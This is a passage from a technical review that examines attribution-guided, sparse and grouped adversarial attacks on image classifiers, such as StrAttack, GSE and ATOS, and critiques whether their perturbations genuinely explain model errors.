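| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 44.0 |
| Plain gradient | 91.7 | 45.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 104.4 | 58.5 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 60.0 |
| Random | 193.8 | 56.1 |

Integrated gradients clearly beat a random ranking but did no better than the plain gradient. Leave-one-out and SHAP, which estimate a feature's importance by removing it, did worse than random on ImageNet. Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, picks features by attacking them and so optimises the quantity in the table, yet it beat the plain gradient by only 10% on MNIST and 3% on ImageNet. An attacker who has the gradient therefore gains little from a more elaborate map.

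Success rates at a fixed budget can hide the cost. In *DDSA*, Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) confined standard attacks to the pixels with the highest integrated gradients and shrank the attacked area from 100% to 40% of the image. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a 60-step PGD attack fell only from 99.87% to 98.64%, while the one-step fast gradient sign method fell from 84.36% to 76.06%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the 60-step attack fell from 89.11% to 83.11%. Every attack they tested succeeded less often each time the area shrank, as expected under an L∞ limit.

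Hu and colleagues conclude that the restriction preserves the attack's effectiveness. But their networks had no defence and they don't state the perturbation size, so a large perturbation may have hidden a loss of strength, as it could in the DI-AA experiments. They found that pixels chosen by integrated gradients raised the classifier's loss more than randomly chosen pixels at every area, but they did not compare them with pixels ranked by the plain gradient.

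Attacks on undefended networks can succeed under far more severe restrictions than this. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This gave the attack about one dimension for every 228 in the image, so the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times the unrestricted size. The perturbation still changed the network's label to "pineapple", and the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

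### Guiding an attack without restricting it

An attack can also favour important pixels without excluding the others. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested this on ten robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including the Bartoldson network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. Every attack in their main comparison used the same images and was allowed the same perturbations. The average absolute change per value could not exceed 4/255, and each value also had its own cap. These caps averaged 12/255.

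Their importance map is the size of the gradient of the true class's logit on the clean image, averaged over the colour channels. After limiting extreme values, they rescale the map so that its mean is one. The attack then maximises

$$J_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, y) + \frac{\lambda}{Db} \sum_{i=1}^{D} (M_i - 1)\sqrt{\delta_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $J_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual loss, $M_i$ is the importance of value $i$, $D$ is the number of values and $b$ is the average budget. The square root is a smooth substitute for $|\delta_i|$. The added term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards changes where importance is above average and penalises them elsewhere.

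The baselines were the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) and APGD with two losses, all adapted to the same limits. Each attack ran for 50 steps from one starting point. The guided attack beat the best baseline on all ten models, by 5.49 to 7.70 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.52 to 7.15 on CIFAR-100 and 7.80 to 17.70 on ImageNet. It used almost exactly as much computation as PMA. Computing the map takes one extra gradient, but when Shirian and Vadaei removed one attack step to compensate, the success rate stayed the same.

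All the attacks could choose from the same perturbations, so the baselines must have missed stronger ones. This may be because they spread their changes too evenly. They put only 10.6% to 11.3% of the total change in the most important tenth of the image, where an even spread would put 10%. An even spread suits an L∞ limit, but here the shared budget was a third of the average cap. For a linear score, the best attack would therefore push roughly the third of the values with the largest weights to their caps.

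In the six-input classifier, spreading the changes evenly can waste much of the attack's budget. With a total L1 budget of 1.2 and a cap of 0.6 per input, which keeps the same ratio, moving every input by 0.2 lowers the score by 2.4, which is not enough for the attack to succeed. Moving only the two most heavily weighted inputs by 0.6 each lowers it by 4.2.

The guided attack also steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, which discards the size of each entry. Its map is made of gradient sizes, so using it restores some of that information. This explanation of the attack's success assumes less than the claim that the map identifies what the network looks for.

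#### What the random map shows

Shirian and Vadaei also varied the map while keeping the rest of the attack the same. They used one model per dataset, with 1,000 images for each CIFAR set and 500 for ImageNet. The random row is an average over five shuffled maps.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
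| Inverted map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| True map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |
| True map, rewarding change everywhere | 3.9% | 13.7% | 20.4% |

A random map, which contains no information about which pixels matter, raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points on every dataset. That is 43% of the true map's gain on CIFAR-10, 31% on CIFAR-100 and 41% on ImageNet. The importance scores therefore account for only about 5.4 of the true map's 9.4-point gain on CIFAR-10. Even the inverted map, which steers the attack towards the least important pixels, did better than no guidance on both CIFAR datasets.

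Shirian and Vadaei conclude that distributing the perturbation unevenly across the image helps the search in itself, though they don't establish how. On CIFAR-10, the share of the perturbation that fell on the most important tenth of the pixels rose from 10.7% without guidance to 13.7% with a random map, even though the random map doesn't favour those pixels. The ordinary loss gradient probably moved some of the perturbation to better places once the guidance had made the distribution uneven.

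The true map still beat the random one by 5.4 to 9.7 points, so importance matters here. But the map is a plain gradient, and the experiment doesn't test whether integrated gradients or deep Taylor decomposition would do as well.

#### Too much guidance

More guidance eventually made the attack worse. The table gives the success rate for each weight, then the share of the change that falls in the most important tenth of the image.

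| Weight $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 share | ImageNet success | ImageNet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.9% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.2 | 20.3% | 26.6% | 36.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.35 | 20.6% | 28.2% | 40.8% | 21.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 29.1% | 41.2% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 16.9% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| 1.0 | 14.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% | 25.7% |

On CIFAR-10, attack success peaked at a weight of 0.35 and had lost more than half of its gain by 1.0, while the perturbation kept getting more concentrated. A perturbation that follows the map more closely is easier to describe as "change the important pixels", so beyond the peak, making it easier to describe in this way weakens the attack, even though the attack can still change any pixel.

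The caps explain part of this. With an average cap three times the average budget, a tenth of the image can hold only about 30% of the total change. At a weight of 0.35 the attack was already close to that limit, so raising the weight further could achieve little there. The added term also depends only on the size of each change, not its sign, so it pushes an important pixel's change further in whatever direction it already has. Because the attack starts from a random perturbation, a large weight may prevent it from reversing changes that start in the wrong direction. Shirian and Vadaei did not test this explanation, but it fits the decline.

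The main results use weights chosen on 100 separate images per dataset, 0.5 for both CIFAR sets and 0.2 for ImageNet. Neither of the two weights that can be checked against the table was the best one, so the main results probably understate what this kind of guidance can do.

#### A better search without a map

The guided attack performed worse than ℓ1-APGD, which uses no attribution map. Croce and Hein introduced ℓ1-APGD in *Mind the Box* as a version of APGD for L1 budgets. At each step, it changes only the values with the largest gradients. It starts with a fifth of the values, then adjusts the number to match the best perturbation found so far. Shirian and Vadaei adapted it to their limits and ran it on one model per dataset.

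| Model | Guided attack | Adapted ℓ1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 17.98% | 32.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 32.53% | 49.19% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.00% | 69.00% |

Shirian and Vadaei acknowledge this and claim only that guidance improves the attacks they combined it with. The gap suggests that much of the improvement came from correcting a search that did not suit an L1 budget. Croce and Hein had found similar flaws in earlier L1 versions of PGD, which enforced the L1 budget and then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Because of this shortcut, the attacks could not reach part of the permitted set.

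In another experiment, Shirian and Vadaei removed the caps on individual values, and the guided attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network in the table on 18.01% of the images. Its average budget of 4/255 per value allows a total L1 size of about 48 over 3,072 values. The ordinary ℓ1-APGD, also without caps, fooled the same network on 84.03% of the same images with a total of only 12. Any perturbation of size 12 is also allowed under a limit of 48, so the guided attack had a successful perturbation available for at least 84% of the images but did not find one for most of those images.

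The guided perturbations were also easier to see, according to standard measures of image similarity. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 17/255, compared with 11/255 to 12/255 for the baselines. Structural similarity to the clean image, where 1 means identical, fell from about 0.98 to 0.95. The result was the same when the comparison included only images on which both attacks succeeded. Concentrating a fixed L1 budget on fewer pixels makes each change larger, so an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed may prefer to spread the changes evenly.

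### Enough for the prediction, but not the best target

So far, "important" has mostly meant that a small change to a pixel has a large effect on the output. A pixel can also be important as evidence for the prediction, but that does not always make it a good pixel to attack, as with the maps in IWA and DI-AA.

Suppose a photograph shows a basket of strawberries. One clearly visible strawberry may be enough for the network to recognise the class, so a map of pixels sufficient for that classification can highlight that strawberry and leave out the rest. An attacker who changes only that strawberry leaves the others to support the correct label. Similarly, if a score equals $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, either input alone keeps the score at 1, so lowering only one of them has no effect.

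In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) built SEAMS to find sufficient pixels. It searches for a small mask that keeps the network's output close to the original when distorted and blurred copies of the image replace everything outside the mask. To compare sufficiency with sensitivity, they ran PGD on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, changing only the 5% of pixels that each attribution method ranked highest. The table gives the success rates at a limit of 8/255 and a separate measure of sufficiency, the average probability of the target class when the input keeps only the top 10% of pixels and an algorithm fills in the rest.

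| Map | Attack success, ViT | Attack success, DeiT | Probability kept, ViT | Probability kept, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 56.5% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| DAVE | 92.6% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 58.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 98.8% | 71.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Gradient times input | 97.5% | 61.2% | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| LeGrad | 90.1% | 65.9% | 26.0% | 27.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 92.6% | 56.5% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

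SEAMS found by a wide margin the most sufficient pixels, meaning those that best preserve the prediction, but they were the worst pixels to attack on ViT and tied for the worst on DeiT. Integrated gradients found the best pixels to attack on both networks. Less sufficient pixels were not always easier to attack, though, since SmoothGrad's were the least sufficient and on DeiT were no easier to attack than those from SEAMS.

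Some of these differences are small. Trędowicz and colleagues describe a test on 100 images, but their success rates are consistent with 81 images for ViT and 85 for DeiT. With those totals, SEAMS and integrated gradients differ by 11 images on ViT and 13 on DeiT, while SEAMS and LeGrad differ by only four on ViT. The sufficiency scores also depend on how well the algorithm can reconstruct the missing pixels. On a smaller transformer, randomly scattered pixels preserved 51.6% of the class probability, while pixels chosen by integrated gradients preserved only 28.3%, because an image is easier to reconstruct from an evenly spread sample.

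The masked-attack experiment doesn't include a control that attacks a random 5% of pixels or one that attacks the whole image. Its results can therefore rank the maps against each other, but they can't show how much strength the attack loses by being restricted to selected pixels, or whether SEAMS's pixels are better to attack than random ones. The arrangement of the pixels may also matter, because SEAMS tends to select compact regions, and a perturbation scattered over the image can reach more of the patches that a transformer divides the image into.

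A prediction can also be sensitive to pixels that contribute nothing visible to it, such as the black background pixels that the $z^+$ rule scores at zero. Hsieh and colleagues show a 7 whose upper left is black. Brightening that area would close the loop and make the digit look like a 9.

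## Can a sparse or grouped perturbation explain a model's error?

Attribution-guided attacks take their support, the set of values they change, from an attribution map. Sparse and grouped attacks search for the support and the changes together. Their developers offer the result as an explanation because it shows that changing certain parts of the image was enough to cause the error. But changing other parts might have worked just as well, as with the patch on the dog's ear. A successful attack also doesn't prove that someone who sees the changed parts can predict the network's next mistake.

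### StrAttack: a charge for each region

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divide an image into small squares and make the attack pay for every square it changes. Their method, StrAttack, minimises

$$f(x+\delta, t) + \gamma \|\delta\|_2^2 + \tau \sum_i \|\delta_{G_i}\|_2$$

while keeping every value valid and every change below an L∞ limit. Here $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss for the target class $t$, and $\delta_{G_i}$ is the part of the perturbation inside square $i$. The squares are 2 by 2 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 13 by 13 on ImageNet. Without the last term and the L∞ limit, this is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

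The last term adds up the L2 sizes of the squares without squaring them, which favours a few large changes over many small ones. For a perturbation with an overall L2 size of 1, the sum is 1 if the whole change is in one square and 2 if it is spread evenly over four, with a size of 0.5 in each.

This penalty has no derivative where a square is unchanged, and the attack is designed to leave most squares unchanged. StrAttack therefore uses ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps four copies of the perturbation, uses each for one part of the problem, and pushes the copies towards the same values. Each round goes as follows.

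1. Shrink the first copy towards zero, to reduce the overall L2 size.
2. Clip the second copy to the allowed range.
3. Shorten every square of the third copy by a fixed length, and set any square shorter than that to zero.
4. Move the fourth copy one gradient step towards the target class, while pulling it towards the other three.
5. Update a running record of how far the copies disagree, which corrects them in the next round.

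Every step has an exact formula. For example, suppose the fixed length in step 3 is 0.1. A square with changes (0.3, 0, 0, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so it keeps four fifths of each change and becomes (0.24, 0, 0, 0.32). A square with changes (0.03, 0.04, 0.03, 0.04) has a length of about 0.07, which is less than 0.1, so all its changes become zero.

The example also shows that the penalty weakens the squares it keeps. StrAttack can correct this with a refinement step that drops the smallest 3% of the nonzero changes, holds the support fixed and optimises again without the group penalty. Xu and colleagues report that this refinement worked for 73% of the perturbations.

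They compared StrAttack with Carlini-Wagner on undefended networks, choosing each target class at random. Both attacks succeeded every time.

| Dataset | Attack | Values changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| MNIST | StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
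| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

On CIFAR-10, StrAttack leaves 84% of the values unchanged, and its L2 size is only 2% larger. On ImageNet it leaves a similar share unchanged, but its L2 size is 56% larger and its largest change is two and a half times as big. Its L1 size is smaller on all three datasets, as one would expect when the increase in size from restricting which values can change depends on the norm. In Xu and colleagues' results, StrAttack has an advantage in L∞ only on MNIST, although they also claim one on CIFAR-10.

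A sparser perturbation isn't always easier to read. Each ImageNet square holds 507 values, so a perturbation that changes 52,328 values must touch at least 104 of the 529 squares. The minimum is 29 squares for the easiest target class and 160 for the hardest. A person looking for a single region behind the error would therefore have many candidates.

Xu and colleagues also trimmed the Carlini-Wagner perturbations until they changed as few values as StrAttack's, and only 6.7% still worked. This shows that the many small changes in a dense perturbation matter, but not that StrAttack found better locations, because the trimmed perturbations were not re-optimized. Xu and colleagues could have used StrAttack's own refinement step to do this.

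On an MNIST network adversarially trained in the way Mądry and colleagues proposed, StrAttack and an L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner both succeeded on 10% of images when the change to each pixel was limited to 0.3. At a limit of 0.4, they succeeded on 99% and 96%. StrAttack changed 279 pixels on average and Carlini-Wagner 723. Grouping does not appear to weaken the attack here, but success rises so sharply between the two limits that the results could easily miss a moderate loss of strength between them.

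### What the interpretability score measures

To support their claim of better interpretability, Xu and colleagues introduced a score. It starts from a simplified version of JSMA's map. With $Z_t$ and $Z_y$ as the logits of the target and true classes, each value gets

$$M_i = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

if increasing it would raise $Z_t$ and lower $Z_y$, and zero otherwise. A mask $B$ then marks the values whose $M_i$ exceeds a threshold, and the interpretability score is the share of the perturbation's length that falls inside the mask:

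$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\|B \odot \delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

With this map, StrAttack scored higher than Carlini-Wagner, but Xu and colleagues admit that the margin does not look significant. The difference was clearer when they used a class activation map instead. This kind of map shows where the evidence for a class lies by adding up the activations in a network's last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance to that class. With it, StrAttack averaged 0.77 and Carlini-Wagner 0.65 over 500 ImageNet examples.

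Neither attack's score can be compared with chance, because Xu and colleagues don't give the mask's size for this comparison. The score uses L2 lengths, so a perturbation that scores 0.77 has 59% of its squared size inside the mask, and one that scores 0.65 has 42%. A perfectly even perturbation scores the square root of the share of the image that the mask covers, which is 0.32 for a mask over a tenth of the image and 0.71 for a mask over half.

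A baseline would not solve two other problems. First, the score ignores whether the attack worked, so random noise placed entirely inside the mask gets a perfect 1 even if the label never changes. Second, the first map is built from the derivatives of two logits that the attack's loss often compares directly. An attack that follows the gradient will tend to change values with large derivatives, and a high score may reflect little more than this tendency.

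The first map can also be wrong about individual pixels because it marks only those that the attack should brighten. A pixel that would be just as useful to darken gets zero, so darkening it lowers the score. But darkening a marked pixel raises the score, even though a small change in that direction works against the attack.

Class activation maps avoid these faults but have a different one. A map for the true class shows roughly where the object is, so a high score means that the attack changed the object, which is little help in explaining why the network chose the new label. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that almost every method it tested produced maps that looked the same for clean and attacked images, and concluded that such maps cannot explain the wrong classification. If a map hardly changes when the prediction does, a perturbation's agreement with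 it is poor evidence about what caused the error.

Xu and colleagues have more direct evidence from photographs that contain both the original object and the target object. Class activation maps made before and after the attack suggest that the perturbation suppresses the region supporting the true class and strengthens the region supporting the target. This plausibly explains the error, but they saw the same two effects with the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the explanation does not depend on the perturbation being sparse or grouped.

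### Does searching for the support work better than using a map?

DI-AA changed 486 values on an undefended network, almost exactly as many as StrAttack changed on CIFAR-10. DI-AA's perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.57, more than four times StrAttack's 0.353. This suggests that choosing which values to change by optimisation works better than choosing them from an attribution map, but the two experiments used different networks and protocols.

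A later test shows how much such details matter. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) ran StrAttack on another CIFAR-10 network with 200 iterations per attack. When the attack had to produce a specified wrong class, its average L2 size was 1.86, which is five times the figure Xu and colleagues reported and larger than DI-AA's. When any wrong class would do, StrAttack changed 118 pixels, or at most 354 values, with an L2 size of 1.02. It still changed fewer values than DI-AA and had a smaller L2 size, but the margins were much narrower than the original figures imply.

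The comparison also doesn't show whether DI-AA chose poor pixels or chose good ones and changed them inefficiently with its fixed step rate. StrAttack's refinement step could separate these two causes, since it accepts any fixed set of pixels. If it found a much smaller perturbation on DI-AA's pixels, the map's selection would not be the problem.

GSE (group-wise sparse and explainable) groups the pixels it changes without using a grid of squares. It starts with a penalty on the square root of each change, which penalises small changes heavily for their size. A change of 0.01 has a penalty of 0.1, while a change of 0.04 has a penalty of only 0.2. After each step, GSE marks the pixels it has changed and blurs the marks. It then lowers the penalty for pixels near a mark and raises it for all the others, so that regions grow outwards from the first changed pixels. After 30 steps on CIFAR-10,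 or 50 on ImageNet, it fixes the set of pixels it can change. For the rest of its 200 steps, it minimises the loss and the L2 size of the perturbation over those pixels alone.

Sadiku and colleagues tested 10,000 images from each dataset. A cluster in the table is a set of changed pixels that touch one another.

| Network | Attack | Success rate | Pixels changed | Clusters | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
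| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | GSE | 100% | 42 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 100% | 118 | 7.5 | 1.02 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 8.4 | 1.50 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 15.3 | 2.31 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | GSE | 98.5% | 14,246 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet, adversarially trained | StrAttack | 100% | 16,163 | 13.5 | 13.2 |

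GSE is better on every measure on the undefended networks. On CIFAR-10 it often produces a single patch, which a person can take in at a glance.

The defended network in the last two rows was much harder to attack than the undefended ResNet50. GSE needed about nine times as many pixels and a perturbation nine times as large. Sadiku and colleagues conclude from these rows that robust networks struggle against GSE, but this network was trained to resist L2 perturbations of up to 3, and both attacks used more than four times that. The defence also made the explanation less useful, since the changed area now covers about 16% of the image.

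Sadiku and colleagues varied the number of steps in GSE's first phase from 10 to 100 on an undefended ResNet50. The average number of clusters fell from 16.3 to 4.4, while the number of changed pixels rose only from 1,260 to 1,433. The L2 size was 1.44 in both cases, and every attack succeeded. An attacker can therefore group the changes into fewer clusters with little drawback. But this makes GSE harder to use for finding which regions caused the error. The network fails on the same images whether the changes form about four clusters or sixteen, so the number of "critical" regions partly reflects a setting of the attack.

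As evidence of explainability, Sadiku and colleagues use the interpretability score and pictures shown next to class activation maps. GSE scored higher than five other attacks, especially at strict thresholds. One of the five, Sparse-RS, is a black-box attack that doesn't use gradients, so its low score on a gradient-based map is unsurprising. Their printed formula for the map also keeps values that meet either of two conditions, whereas Xu and colleagues require both. Unless this is a misprint, the two papers' scores are not comparable.

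### Obscuring and leading noise

Changing fewer pixels might help explain an error if four clusters are too many. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou et al., 2025) argues that earlier sparse attacks could not explain errors because they still changed too many pixels.

Their attack begins with a dense perturbation $\delta$ from an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, then learns a weight $w_i$ for each value. It minimises

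$$J(x + w \odot \delta,\; t) + \lambda \sum_i H(w_i)$$

where $J$ is the classification loss for the wrong label $t$ and $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive weights and 0 otherwise. The attack sets negative weights to zero, so the sum counts the values that remain in use. Like the L0 size itself, a step function has no useful gradient, so Lin and colleagues replace its derivative with a narrow bell curve centred on the jump. A narrower curve is more accurate but makes the search slower.

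At the end, the attack keeps the values whose weights exceed a threshold and discards the weights. Each surviving value $x_i$ then moves in the direction of $\delta_i$ by up to $\min(x_i, 1-x_i)$. This guarantees a valid image, but it lets a mid-grey value move by 0.5, about 32 times the 4/255 limit on the dense perturbation. Completely black or white values can't move, so the attack can't brighten a black background, the approach that worked best for JSMA on MNIST.

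The perturbations are extremely sparse. On undefended networks, Lin and colleagues' attack had a 100% success rate and changed an average of 44 values on CIFAR-10 and 57 of about 150,000 on ImageNet. The L0 version of Carlini-Wagner needed 52 on CIFAR-10 and 424 on ImageNet. When the target was the least likely class, the new attack needed 69 and 136. Lin and colleagues don't report L2 or L∞ sizes, so these figures don't show how visible the changes were.

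Some of the baselines also look weak. FMN, a gradient attack, had to change an average of 106 values on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. In the σ-zero experiments, FMN needed a median of 26 on an adversarially trained one, and σ-zero needed 11. Averages and medians on different networks are not directly comparable, but a defended network should not be that much easier to attack. The ten attacks in the comparison do not include σ-zero.

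Lin and colleagues report success rates of 13.8% on MNIST and 62.5% on CIFAR-10 against networks trained with standard PGD adversarial training. Against a faster form of adversarial training, the rates were 14.6% on MNIST, 66.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on ImageNet. Each rate is the highest in its comparison, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. However, they state no limit on the number of values the attack could change, which makes the rates hard to interpret if there was one. Without a limit, the attack should have succeeded far more often, as σ-zero did.

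Lin and colleagues base the explanation on two pictures. In one, VGG-16 correctly labels a photograph as a candle, and Grad-CAM, a relative of the class activation map, highlights the wick. After the attack, the network labels the photograph "toilet tissue". Lin and colleagues divide the changed pixels into "obscuring noise", which covers the wick, and "leading noise", which falls in an area shaped like a roll of tissue. They divide the perturbation in the other picture, which changes the label from "canoe" to "wing", in the same way.

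Lin and colleagues believe they are the first to explain how perturbations mislead networks, but Xu and colleagues had already described much the same two effects, suppressing the true class and promoting the target. Sparsity makes it possible to test this explanation, because a few dozen pixels are easy to switch on and off. If the "obscuring" and "leading" labels are right, the obscuring pixels alone should lower the logit for "candle" with little effect on "toilet tissue", and the leading pixels alone should raise the logit for "toilet tissue" with little effect on "candle". If both groups change both logits, the labels don't correspond to separate effects. This is quite possible, because JSMA's map gives high scores to pixels that have both effects. Lin and colleagues do not report such a test.

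### ATOS and counterfactual explanations

ATOS, from Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, can produce both scattered and grouped perturbations. Its penalty for groups is

$$r(\delta) = \sum_i \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\|\delta_{G_i}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

The attack starts with a large $\sigma$ and reduces it in stages. With $\sigma = 1$, a group with an L2 size of 0.1 adds about 0.005 to the penalty and a group twice as large adds about four times as much, so the penalty behaves like a squared L2 size. With $\sigma = 0.03$, each of these groups adds almost exactly 1, so the penalty is close to the number of perturbed groups. σ-zero uses a similar approximation for single values.

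The groups are overlapping windows, which keeps the changes together. With 4-by-4 windows that move one pixel at a time, a pixel away from the image's edge belongs to 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels activates 32 windows, but changing two neighbours activates only 20 because they share 12. StrAttack's fixed squares lack this property when they don't overlap, because two neighbouring pixels on either side of a boundary fall in two groups.

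An optional second penalty reduces the largest changes. Finally, ATOS rounds the image to 8-bit values, which turns tiny changes into zero, and checks that the attack still works. If it doesn't, ATOS puts more weight on the classification loss and starts again.

Because ATOS can run with or without grouping, its results give a rare direct estimate of how much grouping weakens the attack. The table shows the average number of pixels changed on undefended networks, without the second penalty. The hardest target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ATOS succeeded on every image.

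| Network | Any wrong label, scattered | Any wrong label, grouped | Hardest target, scattered | Hardest target, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 15 | 16 | 52 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 98 | 666 | 396 | 1,957 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 211 | 860 | 501 | 2,644 |

Grouped perturbations changed 2.5 to 7 times as many pixels as ungrouped ones. Heshmati and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, so the ratios are rough, but grouping increased the number of changed pixels every time. Scattering the changes is therefore better for an attacker who only wants to change few pixels. Grouping does give a person something to look at, a benefit the pixel count doesn't measure.

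Heshmati and colleagues write that grouped ATOS changes fewer pixels than competing attacks in most cases. Against GSE it did so in three of six comparisons, although GSE failed on up to 1.6% of the images. They also count how many overlapping 8-by-8 blocks each perturbation touches, and ATOS touches the fewest on all three networks. But for the vision transformer, the block counts are identical to the pixel counts, at 860 and 2,644. A pixel that isn't near the image's edge lies in 64 such blocks, so at least one of the two sets of counts is probably wrong.

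With the second penalty, ATOS beat StrAttack. On ResNet152 with the hardest target, it changed 3,455 pixels by at most 0.05 on average, compared with 22,894 pixels and 0.076 for StrAttack. It also had a higher interpretability score.

Another result casts further doubt on that score. The attack in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) directly penalises the number of changed groups. Heshmati and colleagues found that its interpretability score was similar to that of ATOS, but on CIFAR-10 it reached the hardest target for only 51% of the images, while ATOS always succeeded. Since the score barely differed despite this gap in success, it does not measure what caused the error.

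#### When the changed image really shows the new class

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the network to give another answer. Heshmati and colleagues propose ATOS to produce such explanations for robust networks. They used two ImageNet models from RobustBench, a Swin-L transformer and a ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse, which keep 59.56% and 58.22% accuracy under AutoAttack.

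The demonstration uses two sample images, each attacked on both models with and without a chosen target. The changes are easy to see, and Heshmati and colleagues describe them as replacing key parts of the original object with features of the new class. In the untargeted attack on one image, both models predicted "snail", but the changes differed between models. The researchers take this difference as a sign that ATOS shows how each network recognizes the class. StrAttack also fooled both models on both images, though the researchers judged some of its changes less meaningful.

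Heshmati and colleagues report that the same method did not produce meaningful changes on ordinary networks, and conclude that these networks lack interpretability. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found that adversarial training made a network's weights easier to interpret. The interpretable features in the counterfactuals may therefore come mostly from the robust networks, and grouping may only arrange them more neatly. Running ATOS without grouping on the same two models would help settle this.

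A convincing counterfactual also leaves no error to explain. If the altered picture really looks like a snail, then "snail" is a reasonable answer. The picture may still show which features the network uses to recognize a snail. In an adversarial error, however, people still see the original object, and a perturbation explains the error best when it shows why the network no longer recognizes that object. Grouped attacks on ordinary networks produce this kind of error, but on these networks the perturbations are least meaningful to people.

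Some patterns in the support reflect the network's design. On the vision transformer, Heshmati and colleagues noticed that even the scattered changes followed the grid of patches into which the model divides its input. Someone looking only for parts of a bird would probably miss this pattern.

#### Could anyone use the explanation?

The papers on StrAttack, GSE, ATOS and the attack by Lin and colleagues include pictures that look reasonable, but none tests whether people can use them. A useful explanation should help someone predict what the network will do next. One could show volunteers where a grouped attack changed several photographs of candles, then ask which of two equally large changes to each new candle photograph will fool the network. A second group would see Carlini-Wagner perturbations, and a third would see patches in random places. If the first group did no better than the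 third, the grouped perturbations would not have explained the error, despite being easy to look at.

A similar test can be done without volunteers. If the network misses the candle because the noise covers the wick, then covering the wicks of other candles with the same kind of noise should lower the "candle" logit more than covering an equal area of wax. The attack should be run only on the first photograph, because rerunning it on each new image would find a perturbation that fools the network whether or not the explanation is right.

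## What do attacks on internal neurons and recognisable features reveal?

An attack can target neurons inside the network that support the correct label, using the gradient to find the pixels that disturb them. It can also add a recognisable feature, such as a baseball or a written word. Such attacks can reveal more about what a network has learned than a list of important pixels can, but their strength is harder to measure.

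### Attacks on important neurons

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, set out to make perturbations that transfer. They argue that ordinary gradient attacks exploit quirks of one network, whereas most networks rely on similar features of the object itself. Their attack, FIA, therefore works on the activations $f_k(x)$ of a middle layer. It gives each neuron a weight $\Delta_j$, which is the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to that neuron, averaged over 30 copies of the image with random pixels blanked out. The averaging should keep the gradients that belong to the object and cancel those that depend on fine detail. FIA then minimises

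$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_j \Delta_j \, f_k(x')_j$$

within an L∞ budget of 16/255. This lowers the activations that support the correct label and raises those that count against it. The search takes ten steps of the momentum iterative method (MIM), which follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone.

NAA, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, takes its weights from integrated gradients. The share of the output that passes through neuron $j$ is

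$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - x^0_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j} \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

where $y_j$ is the neuron's activation, $x^0$ is a black image, and both derivatives vary along the straight line from $x^0$ to $x$. Computing this exactly would take nearly a million gradient operations at each point on the line. Zhang, Wu and colleagues assume that the two derivatives vary independently, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The formula then shrinks to

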